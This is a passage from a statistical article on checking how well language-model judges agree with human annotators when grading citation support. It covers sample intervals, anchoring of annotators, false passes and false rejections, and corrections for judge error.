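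The interval published by Seo and colleagues likewise applies to the mix of citations in their sample. They took 10 supported and 4 fabricated citations from each of the ten systems, then added 60 from three intermediate grades, which include claims that drop an important qualifier. Those grades make up 30% of the sample but are uncommon in the full set. The extra cases help test the judge on fine distinctions, but a random draw of its verdicts would give a different kappa from the sample's 0.858.

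A paper that samples by verdict should report both the confusion table and the number of each verdict in the full set, so that readers can do the weighting themselves.

### Claims from the same answer

The intervals so far assume that each pair is a separate piece of evidence. Claims from one answer often share a source, a topic and a writing style, so a judge that misreads one is more likely to misread the next. If each answer contributes m claims and the judge's errors within an answer have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth

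n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent claims. With 10 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 100 claims carry the information of about 36. If exact agreement is 90%, its margin of error grows from 6 to 10 percentage points.

Labeling more claims from the same answers helps very little. With this correlation, ten answers can give no more information than 50 independent claims, however many claims each answer contains. Labeling one claim from each of 50 answers is better than labeling ten from each of five.

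Correlated errors within papers probably affected the test of important references described above. Patel and colleagues had 11 annotators, who each chose one paper and labelled at least 12 of its references, for a total of more than 130. They report agreement above 70% on every task. If the labels were independent, the interval around 70% agreement would be about 62% to 78%. If errors within a paper had a correlation of 0.2, the labels would be equivalent to about 41 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 56% to 84%.

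The 70 clinical pairs are less likely to depend on one another. The study has 3,108 answers with an average of 2.3 judged claims each, so a draw of 70 would seldom take two from the same answer. A few pairs probably share a question, though, because all 14 models answered the same 222 questions.

Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance. A bootstrap that redraws whole answers instead of single claims allows for it without requiring an estimate.

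### New systems, topics and judges

An interval applies only to the population that supplied the sample. It does not account for a change in the systems, the topic, the prompt or the judge, which can cause a larger error than sampling does. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been deliberately altered.

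A judge's agreement can also vary with the system it grades. In the clinical study, the kappa between deepseek-v4-flash and a second judge, gpt-5-mini, was 0.87 on claims from glm-5.2 but 0.62 on claims from gpt-5.4. Part of the gap reflects the mix of verdicts, since far more of gpt-5.4's claims were judged fully supported. The human sample is too small to explain the rest, because its 70 pairs include only five per model across 14 models. If the judge were wrong on a third of one model's claims, a sample of five would contain no errors 13% of the time.

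Changing the answering system's instructions also changes the text the judge evaluates. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to choose quotes that support every point of a claim, the quotes became 27% longer overall, and the rate at which the judge found full support rose by an average of 11.3 points. The rise may well be real, because longer quotes contain more evidence, but the original 70 labels cannot confirm that the judge is equally accurate on longer quotes.

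The judge's verdicts also depend on the evidence it is given. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello showed Gemini 3 Flash the videos for 997 claims, about half of which it had rejected on the text alone. With the videos, it found support for 62.6% of the claims, a net shift of about 125. The earlier rejections may have been correct readings of the transcripts, but the judge reversed roughly a quarter of them once it could see what was on screen.

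Checking a new judge takes less work than checking a new answering system, because human labels do not depend on the judge. Researchers can run a new model or prompt on the old pairs and compare the results with the existing labels. If they used those pairs to improve the prompt, they need fresh ones for the final test. A new answering system or topic always needs new labels. Researchers should also record the exact version of the judge model, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. Seo and colleagues, for example, specify the July 2024 release of gpt-4o-mini.

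### Current practice

Only one of the five recent studies below reports an interval for its judge's agreement with people. The last column gives approximate intervals for the other four, calculated with the methods above.

| Study | Sample | Annotators | Statistic | Interval in the paper | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 70 claims with quotes | 2, both on every pair | Kappa 0.858 and 0.810 | No | 0.75 to 0.97 and 0.69 to 0.93 |
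| Seo and colleagues | 200 citations | 3, majority label | Kappa 0.858 | Yes | 0.79 to 0.91, as published |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | 203 claims, 49 of them labelled twice | 2 | Exact agreement 80.4% to 95.0% | No | 72% to 87% for the lowest, 89% to 98% for the highest |
| Patel and colleagues | More than 130 labels on important references | 11 | Exact agreement, reported as above 70% for each task | No | 56% to 84% for an agreement of 70%, if errors within a paper correlate at 0.2 |
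| Capozzi and Helbing | 40 judgements of answer correctness | Not stated | Pearson 0.721 | No | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Capozzi and Helbing calculate bootstrap intervals when they compare versions of their own system, and Patel and colleagues test whether the best system beats the runner-up by more than chance would explain. Both teams know how to estimate uncertainty, but they report the judge's agreement with people as a single figure.

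### Telling a kappa of 0.6 from 0.8

The required sample depends on the labels as well as on the two kappas. Take the easiest case, with two labels, half the pairs supported and a judge that passes half. Chance agreement is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.6 means 80% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.8 means 90%. Suppose the judge's true kappa is 0.8 and the researchers want an 80% chance of ruling out 0.6 at the usual 5% level. The number of pairs is

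n = [1.96√(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84√(0.9 × 0.1)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 108.

If the pairs come ten to an answer with a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises by a factor of 2.8 to about 300.

Comparing two judges takes more labels because both kappas are uncertain. If one judge has a kappa of 0.6 and the other 0.8, telling them apart takes about 200 pairs for each. Testing both judges on the same pairs halves the human labelling, since each label serves for both. If the judges also tend to make the same mistakes, the number falls further, to about 115 pairs when the weaker judge repeats three quarters of the better one's errors.

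The number of pairs needed rises most when failures are rare. When 95% of the pairs are supported, kappas of 0.6 and 0.8 correspond to exact agreement of 96.2% and 98.1%. Ruling out a kappa of 0.6 for a single judge then takes roughly 600 randomly drawn pairs, only about 30 of which will be unsupported.

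## Blinding and the quality of the human labels

If annotators see the judge's verdict before they choose their own label, the measured agreement may be too high. A larger sample collected the same way would narrow the interval around the agreement figure but would not remove this bias. Blinded annotators still make mistakes, which can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

### Labelling, editing and approving

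Papers use the term "human validation" for three procedures. Annotators may label each claim without seeing the judge's verdict, see the verdict and correct it where they disagree, or read the verdict with the judge's reasoning and say whether it is acceptable.

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) uses a judge to decide whether a system's answer to a question means the same as a reference answer. An expert labelled 300 answers without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with the judge on 90% of them. The paper describes this as well within the usual range of agreement between people. But only one expert labelled the answers, so the study did not measure how often two people would agree on this task.

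*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators to approve or reject a judge's scores instead of giving their own. The judge scored ten research reports on a total of 254 criteria for report quality. Five annotators read each score with the judge's reasoning and marked it "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" in 1,238 of 1,270 cases, or 97.5%. An annotator who would have given a lower score can still find the judge's score reasonable, so two judges could give the same report different scores and both be approved. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that this judge is more accurate than the one with 90% agreement.

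The paper also reports an AC1 of 0.95 between the annotators as a sign of high agreement. However, the 32 "unreasonable" marks were spread over 29 different criteria, so the annotators rarely objected to the same score. If each annotator had objected to 2.5% of the scores at random, they would have objected to about 30 criteria between them, and AC1 would have been the same. The figures therefore give no evidence that the annotators could recognise a bad score.

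### How a suggested label changes the human one

People who see a possible answer before giving their own tend to stay close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, tested it on four policy experts, who assigned topics from a list of 20 to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview unaided and on another with topics suggested by GPT-4, which the expert was to check and correct. The table gives the kappa between each expert and GPT-4:

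| Expert | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| **Average** | 0.44 | 0.72 |

All four experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they could see its suggestions, although the third expert's agreement barely rose. Choi and colleagues attribute the rise to anchoring. Some of it may have been a real improvement in the labels, since a suggestion can point to a topic the expert had overlooked. In either case, the higher kappa doesn't measure how much the experts would have agreed with GPT-4 on their own.

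*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. These majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's labels by 40% when the workers saw no suggestions and by 81% to 87% when they did. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

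The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The largest rise, from 0.20 to 0.76, was on a theme about health education by community organisations. GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the entire improvement came from the change in the human labels.

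Carelessness is unlikely to explain the effect, because the workers failed simple test questions at about the same rate with and without suggestions, and those who saw suggestions were no faster. Taking the majority vote of five workers did not remove the effect, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

Even moderate anchoring can change the conclusion of a validation study. Suppose two labels are equally common, and an annotator working blind would disagree with the judge on 20% of claims. If the annotator sees the judge's verdicts and adopts them on half of those claims, exact agreement rises from 80% to 90% and kappa from 0.6 to 0.8.

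Even if annotators can't see the judge's verdicts, they may adjust their labels to fit if they know that the sample contains a fixed number of pairs with each verdict, as the clinical sample does. It is safer not to tell them the quotas.

### Blind and edited labels in TREC 2024

Anchoring might be weaker when annotators judge citations than when they choose themes, because whether a passage supports a sentence is less open to interpretation. The TREC study by Thakur and colleagues provides the most direct evidence, because its annotators labelled some citations blind and edited a model's labels for others.

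The study covered 45 submissions from research groups, each answering questions from Bing's search logs. Annotators compared each sentence with the first passage it cited. On 22 topics, they labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 pairs and could change it. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56% of the blind pairs and 72% of the pairs where they saw its label. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current judges, but the effect of showing annotators a label does not depend on the judge's age.

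The published totals are enough to work out kappa for both conditions:

| | Full | Partial | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind topics, annotators | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 | 6,742 |
| Blind topics, GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 | 6,742 |
| Edited topics, annotators | 1,812 | 1,076 | 1,277 | 4,165 |
| Edited topics, GPT-4o | 2,045 | 1,330 | 790 | 4,165 |

On the blind topics, the annotators chose full support for 40.8% of pairs, partial for 24.5% and none for 34.7%. GPT-4o's shares were 46.1%, 35.9% and 18.0%. Chance agreement is therefore

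0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 = 0.339,

and kappa is (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.33. On the edited topics, chance agreement is 0.354 and kappa is (0.721 − 0.354) / (1 − 0.354) = 0.57. On the Landis and Koch scale, editing would move the same judge from "fair" to near the top of "moderate".

The totals and the published percentages also show how often the annotators gave the same label as GPT-4o for each of its verdicts:

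| GPT-4o's verdict | Same label, blind | Same label, editing |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

Blinded and unblinded annotators differed most on verdicts of partial support. Blinded annotators agreed with only a third of these verdicts and labelled 42% of them as no support, while annotators who could see the verdict agreed with well over half. Partial support is often a close call, and people probably defer to the verdict most readily when they are unsure.

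Differences between the topics could also explain part of the gap. GPT-4o's mix of verdicts differed slightly between the two sets, but this explains very little, because applying the agreement rate for each verdict under blind labelling to the mix on the edited topics gives an overall agreement of only 57%. The edited topics may also have been easier to judge, which is harder to rule out. Nobody labelled the same topic both ways, so the study cannot show how much of the remaining 15 points comes from easier topics and how much from anchoring. Randomly assigning the pairs within each topic to blind labelling or editing would have separated the two effects.

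Despite the low agreement on single pairs, GPT-4o ranked the submissions much as people did. The Kendall correlation between the two sets of submission scores was above 0.79 in both conditions. With 45 submissions, and ignoring ties, this means people and GPT-4o disagreed on the order of at most about 104 of the 990 pairs of submissions. GPT-4o could therefore rank submissions fairly well with a kappa of 0.33, but a kappa that low gives little reason to trust any one verdict.

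### A second look at the disagreements

When a judge and an annotator disagree, either may be wrong. Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch. On the pairs from the blind condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original annotator 31% of the time, and chose the remaining label 18% of the time. On the edited pairs, this person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the original annotator 37% of the time.

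Some of the original labels were wrong. One sentence said that Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gave both ages and used the word "age-appropriate", but the annotator chose "no support". Other annotators marked sentences as fully supported when the passage contained none of the information in them, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that these annotators relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different mistakes, sometimes overlooking the end of a sentence or choosing "partial support" when the passage shared only the sentence's general theme.

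The follow-up is good evidence that many of the disputed labels, which made up 44% of the blind pairs, were not GPT-4o's errors. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right, because it depends on one person, who also rejected almost half of GPT-4o's labels. The human readers also differed in strictness. On the disputed pairs, the original annotators chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, and the independent person chose "full support" half the time. GPT-4o looks more lenient than the original annotators but may be stricter than the independent person.

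Thakur and colleagues also report that, on the disputed pairs from the blind condition, the independent person had a kappa of 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the original annotator. These low figures can't be judged by ordinary standards because the selection removed every pair on which GPT-4o and the annotator agreed, including all the easy ones they both got right. On the pairs that remain, a third person who agrees with one of them must disagree with the other.

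Suppose three people each label 85% of pairs correctly, their errors are independent, and the two possible labels are equally common. Any two of them have a kappa of 0.49 on the full set. On the pairs where two of them disagree, the third agrees with each of them half the time and so has a kappa of 0 with both, even though all three are equally accurate.

Correcting human labels only where they differ from the judge's also distorts agreement, because the corrections can add matches but never remove them. If the independent person's labels replaced the original ones on the disputed blind pairs, GPT-4o's agreement would rise from 56% to about 78%. But even a person who picked one of the three labels at random would raise it to about 71%, because a third of the picks would match GPT-4o. A fair recheck also includes pairs on which the judge and the annotator agreed, mixed in so that the reviewer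 cannot tell which pairs were disputed. Rechecking the agreed pairs is also the only way to find claims that both got wrong.

A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, labelled the same 537 pairs with GPT-4o's prompt. On the pairs from the blind condition, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original annotators. The two models agreed with each other much more than GPT-4o agreed with the independent person. Both models chose partial support for about half of the pairs, which suggests that they share a bias toward the middle label, although both may often have been right. If they do share this bias, they will often make the same mistake, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct. Labels proposed by a panel of models can have the same weakness.

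### Agreement between people

Many studies compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. This comparison is useful because two careful readers who often disagree probably face a hard task or unclear instructions. However, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. For example, if two people each label 85% of pairs correctly, with two possible labels and independent errors, they agree with each other on only 74.5% of pairs, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 85%.

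The clinical pairs show what can be learned from comparing three raters. Suppose that no two of the three ever made an error on the same pair. Each disagreement then comes from exactly one error, so the numbers of disagreements give three equations:

- first annotator's errors + judge's errors = 6
- second annotator's errors + judge's errors = 8
- first annotator's errors + second annotator's errors = 6

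The only solution is 2 errors for the first annotator, 4 for the second and 4 for the judge. By this estimate, the judge is right on 66 of the 70 pairs, or 94%, and is as accurate as the second annotator. The estimate depends on its assumption. If all three misread the same quote in the same way, the pair counts as correct for all of them, and if the judge shares some errors with one annotator, the calculation underestimates the judge's error rate.

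Using several annotators can produce a more accurate reference label. If annotators are each right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority label is right 94% of the time with three annotators and 97% with five. The gain disappears when annotators make the same mistakes, as they may if they follow the same faulty guideline or see the same suggestion. With three possible labels, three annotators can each choose a different one, so the researchers need a way to break ties.

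When annotators disagree, a common solution is adjudication, in which another person or the annotators together decide the final label. The researchers should publish the annotators' agreement from before this step, since it shows how difficult the task was. Whoever settles the disagreements should not see the judge's verdicts either, because the verdicts can influence the final label even if the first round was blind.

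### What experts add

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied how annotators' knowledge affects their agreement with a judge. They hired five experts, four with doctorates, to assess AI-written reports answering computer science questions. When two experts compared the same pair of reports and could declare a tie, they agreed only 55.0% of the time. The judge's overall scores matched the experts' preferences at nearly the same rate, 51.6%.

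In another part of the study, the experts rated the citations separately, first on questions close to their own fields and then on questions they had written about subjects they knew intimately. The experts and the judge put reports in the same order on citation recall in 63.3% of 60 pairs for the nearby questions and 53.3% of 75 pairs for the experts' own. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations of how a claim should be supported.

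That explanation is plausible, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 27 points, even if every pair of reports is treated as independent. The questions and one of the systems that wrote the reports also changed between the two settings.

Agreement was also lower in both settings because the experts and the judge were often assessing different claims. The experts had chosen five to eight important claims from each report, while the judge made its own selection. When the researchers gave both the same claims, agreement rose to 69% on citation recall and 75% on citation precision. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

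The researchers in this study also showed experts the judge's answer and reasons when the two had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant to the question. The experts firmly kept their own answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. They often switched to the judge's answer on questions close to their fields, but were more likely to treat the difference as a matter of opinion on their own questions. Asking people to approve a judge's verdicts may therefore overstate its accuracy most when they know the subject less well.

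Subject knowledge can both help and hinder an annotator judging citation support. Someone who labels claims about drug doses or court rulings must understand the terms well enough to see whether the source says the same thing. But an expert may fill a gap in the source from memory, as the TREC annotators seem to have done. The instructions should require annotators to judge only what the cited text establishes, even when they know the claim is true.

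### When people and the judge follow different rules

Some disagreements remain even when everyone reads carefully, because the person and the judge apply different rules. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined whether language models can write correct entries in BibTeX, a standard reference format. A program could check most of the fields in each entry. For the others, a judge decided whether the value was partly correct, taken from a different paper or made up. One person independently relabelled 521 of these fields and agreed with the judge on 419, for a kappa of 0.67.

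Two fields accounted for most of the disagreements. One was the entry type, such as journal article or conference paper. The judge treated a wrong type as made up, while the person treated a related type as partly correct, and they disagreed on 37 of 39 cases. The other was the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. When a model gave the DOI of a paper's preprint instead of the published version's, the judge treated it as belonging to a different paper, while the person treated it as partly correct. Kappa was 0.77 without entry types and 0.84 without either field.

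Rao and Callison-Burch attribute 66 of the 102 disagreements to these two differences in rules, 37 on entry types and 29 on DOIs. But their confusion table contains only 16 cases in total in which the judge chose "a different paper" and the person chose "partly correct", so at least 13 of the 29 disagreements on DOIs must have a cause other than the preprint rule.

The kappa of 0.84 covers only the other seven fields, so it cannot justify the judge's verdicts on entry types and DOIs, which the researchers still used in their results. The dispute hardly affects the main accuracy figures, because all three labels count as errors, but it does affect the reported shares of invented and partly correct values.

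The AIS framework lets a reader work out George Harrison's age from his date of birth, but a judge may be instructed to accept only what the source states directly. If the annotators follow AIS, they will disagree with that judge whenever a claim needs a simple calculation. Dropping those claims would raise kappa without making the judge better at grading them. It is better to choose one rule, put it in both the annotators' instructions and the judge's prompt, and measure agreement again on new claims.

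### When one label covers several facts

Annotators may also depart from a clear rule. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examines human labels for document summaries. Under the usual standard, a summary passes only if the document supports every sentence. But people normally give one label to the whole summary, and they may pass it because most of it is right.

The researchers had five language models judge every sentence in summaries from four benchmarks, then combined the sentence verdicts in two ways. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence gives the whole summary a score of 0. Under averaging, a summary with two supported sentences out of three scores 0.67. They then checked which score correlated better with the human labels.

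Averaged verdicts agreed with the human labels better than verdicts under the strict rule did for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on each of the others. On HaluEval, for example, Qwen3-32B's verdicts correlated with the human labels at 0.47 when averaged and 0.39 under the strict rule. Errors by the models could produce a similar pattern, because a single false alarm changes the strict score completely and the average only slightly. The researchers therefore calculated how many errors the models could make before this became a problem. They labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that every model stayed within the limit.

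They also looked for mistakes directly, in summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator read 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 (78%) were unsupported. This is strong evidence that people had passed summaries containing errors. It doesn't show how common such errors are overall, because the review covered only the most suspicious cases, which made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the benchmark.

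Such labels can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. If annotators miss one false sentence in an otherwise sound summary, a judge that also misses it will agree with them more than a judge that correctly rejects the summary. Labelling each sentence separately helps but may not be enough. On two further datasets, the researchers split sentences into smaller claims and again found that averaging fitted the human labels better. Annotators had passed some sentences that contained unsupported details.

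The same habit could affect the line between full and partial support. For example, the quote supported everything in the clinical claim about low-dose aspirin except the starting week. An annotator who averages might label this full support because the quote covers most of the claim, so a judge that followed the definition and labeled it partial support would appear too strict.

Averaging may also explain some of the four clinical pairs that the first annotator rated fully supported and the judge rated only partially supported. Or the judge may have been too strict, since it gives the lower rating in unclear cases. The researchers could check by having annotators list the facts in each claim, mark whether the quote supports each one, and rate the claim fully supported only if the quote supports them all.

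## False passes, false rejections and the reported citation rate

A judge makes a *false pass* when it accepts a citation that does not support the claim, and a *false rejection* when it rejects one that does. The false pass rate is the share of unsupported pairs that the judge passes, or 1 minus its specificity. The false rejection rate is the share of supported pairs that it rejects, or 1 minus its sensitivity. False passes raise the published support rate and false rejections lower it, but both count as disagreements in kappa.

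Leung and colleagues tested two judges whose kappas are almost equal and whose errors mostly run in opposite directions. Both read the same 624 claim-citation pairs, 115 of them supported. The published rates imply these counts:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported pairs passed | 94 of 115 | 61 of 115 |
| Unsupported pairs passed | 71 of 509 | 12 of 509 |
| False rejection rate | 18.3% | 47.0% |
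| False pass rate | 13.9% | 2.4% |
| Support rate reported | 26.4% | 11.7% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The support rate is 18.4% according to the benchmark's own labels. A developer who looked only at kappa would have no reason to prefer either judge, and would publish a figure either 8 points too high or 7 points too low.

Sometimes all of a judge's errors are in the same direction. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a judge to look for sensitive diagnoses in 300 generated texts and had a blinded annotator label the same texts. The annotator rejected 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts and found no diagnosis that the judge had missed, so the judge's count was about 60% too high.

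The term "false positive" can be confusing because studies use it differently. Leung and colleagues use it for a bad citation that the judge accepts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses it for a sound answer that the judge wrongly flags, because its judge looks for errors. This corresponds to a false rejection. In that study, rewording the prompt mainly reduced wrongful flags by the commercial judges, but made a small open model, Llama-3-8B, shift towards missing errors.

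### A benchmark with planted errors

Leung and colleagues wanted to know how good a judge must be before developers can use its verdicts as the reward for training a model. False passes would reward the model for bad citations, and false rejections could teach it to cite less or hedge more.

Their benchmark is one long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to the history of the postal system. They altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect, inflating a number or linking to a real page on the wrong topic. One altered claim is that the Taylor series is a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite one.

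Each of the 624 pairs has two yes-or-no labels, one for whether the source is relevant and one for whether it supports the facts, making 1,248 decisions. Six language models proposed the labels and a person reviewed them all. The reviewer confirmed the 870 decisions on which the models were unanimous and settled the other 378. In the final labels, 79.3% of the sources are relevant. The alterations alone cannot explain why so few claims count as supported, because roughly 250 pairs should contain unaltered claims and at most 115 of those have support.

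GPT-5-mini had the highest kappa on relevance, at 0.636, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest on support, at 0.701. The eight judges' false rejection rates differ by far more than chance would explain, with intervals of 12% to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini and 38% to 56% for GPT-OSS-120B. The other six judges fall between these two. Leung and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are statistically indistinguishable is therefore too broad. It is based on F1 scores on support, which ran from 0.649 to 0.750 with overlapping 95% intervals. F1 is only one measure, and overlapping intervals can hide a real difference, especially when all the judges read the same pairs.

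All eight judges were too strict on relevance, passing 42.9% to 72.0% of the sources. On support, they rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the claims that stated the opposite of the truth. The paper therefore identifies false rejection as the main problem on support. But GPT-5.4-mini made 71 false passes and only 21 false rejections, because the benchmark contains so many unsupported claims. If 80% of 1,000 claims were supported, the same error rates would produce about 28 false passes and 146 false rejections.

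The rankings changed on the 378 disputed decisions. On support, GPT-5.4-mini rose to first with an F1 of 0.780, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.750 to 0.672. On relevance, GPT-5-mini stayed first but dropped from 0.908 to 0.832, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.700 to 0.420. Only 115 of the disputed decisions concern support, so chance may explain some of the reordering there. F1 also depends on the share of supported pairs, which probably differs among the disputed ones.

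The benchmark has other weaknesses. All its pairs come from one document, so the intervals do not account for how the judges' performance might differ on another report. The reviewer worked from the models' labels, which may have anchored the reviewer's decisions. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, the two winners, were also the only two of the eight judges on the labelling panel. When the panel was unanimous and the reviewer agreed, each panel member's vote necessarily matched the final label, so the same model would usually match it again when tested as a judge.

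Leung and colleagues reply that the disputed decisions allow a comparison independent of the panel. GPT-5-mini kept its lead on those decisions, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not, so Opus may have benefited from being on the panel. The comparison between GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B is less open to this bias because neither model was on the panel.

### Whole reports and unplanned errors

When researchers plant errors, they know the type and location of each fault in advance. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to test 14 judges on the work of research agents. They took an agent's final report, or the record of its searches and reasoning, and changed one passage to introduce one fault, such as a citation that does not support its claim. Two annotators checked that each change had worked and agreed with a kappa of 0.86, which reflects the quality of the test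 set rather than the performance of the judges.

Each judge scored the original and the altered version separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The best success rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in final reports.

These rates are much lower than the 86% or more that Leung and colleagues found, but the tasks are very different. Leung and colleagues' judges compared one claim with one source and answered yes or no. In REFLECT, a judge rated a whole report, where one bad citation may not change the rating, and equal ratings counted as failures. When judges scored reports one passage at a time, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. This is good evidence for checking citations one by one, but it is not evidence about false rejections, because a judge that rated every report harshly could still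 rate the originals slightly higher.

Text that researchers leave unaltered may also contain errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges flagged some answers that had avoided the planted false claim, which looked like false alarms. A human review of 25 such cases found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different, real error. Of the other three, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. A benchmark that treats all unaltered claims as supported can therefore make a judge look stricter than it is. Leung and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling every pair.

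### From the true rate to the reported rate

A judge passes some of the supported claims and some of the unsupported ones. Its sensitivity gives the first share and its false pass rate the second, so on average

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Take the invented judge from the discussion of kappa, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same two values. Out of 1,000 claims, it would pass the following:

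| True support rate | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Reported rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 240 | 42% | +22 points |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 675 | 75 | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 855 | 15 | 87% | −8 points |

The reported citation rate is too high for systems whose true rate is below 75% and too low for systems above it. At 75%, false passes and false rejections cancel out. This threshold is the false pass rate divided by the sum of the false pass and false rejection rates, here 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10).

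For GPT-5.4-mini, the reported rate of supported citations equals the true rate when the true rate is 43%. Its reported rate was too high on the adversarial benchmark, where the true rate was 18.4%, but with the same error rates it would report only 68% for a system whose true rate was 80%. GPT-OSS-120B would report 43% for that system. Whether a judge is lenient or strict therefore depends on the true rate.

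Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate,

where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. This is Youden's J, named after William Youden, who proposed it for diagnostic tests in 1950. It is the slope of the line that relates the reported rate to the true one. With a J of 0.6, a true difference of 10 points between two systems appears as 6 points. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes supported and unsupported claims equally often has a J of 0, and its reported rate is the same however good the citations are. GPT-5.4-mini has a J of 0.68 and GPT-OSS-120B a J of 0.51, so the first preserves more of a true difference even though their kappas are nearly equal.

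### Working back to the true rate

The equation can also be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for language-model judges. If the invented judge's reported rate is 60%, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 50%.

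In practice, researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and the errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues give an approximate standard error:

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J

Here p is the reported rate, t is the corrected rate, n is the number of claims the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims with human labels. With 1,000 judged claims and 100 human labels of each kind, the standard error is 0.052, so the corrected rate is 50% plus or minus about 10 points. The uncorrected 60% has a margin of only 3 points, so its interval excludes the true value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with this judge, uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while corrected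 intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

A study with 200 human labels can more simply ignore the judge and estimate the support rate directly from the labels. On a random sample of 200 claims, half of them supported, the margin of error is 7 points, compared with 10 points for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that if sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the claims are supported, the corrected judge does better only when J is above about 0.71, even with unlimited machine verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

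Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sources of information differently. The judge grades every claim, people label a random sample of the same claims, and the average difference between the human and machine labels in the sample corrects the judge's overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all claims + (human rate in sample − judge's rate in sample).

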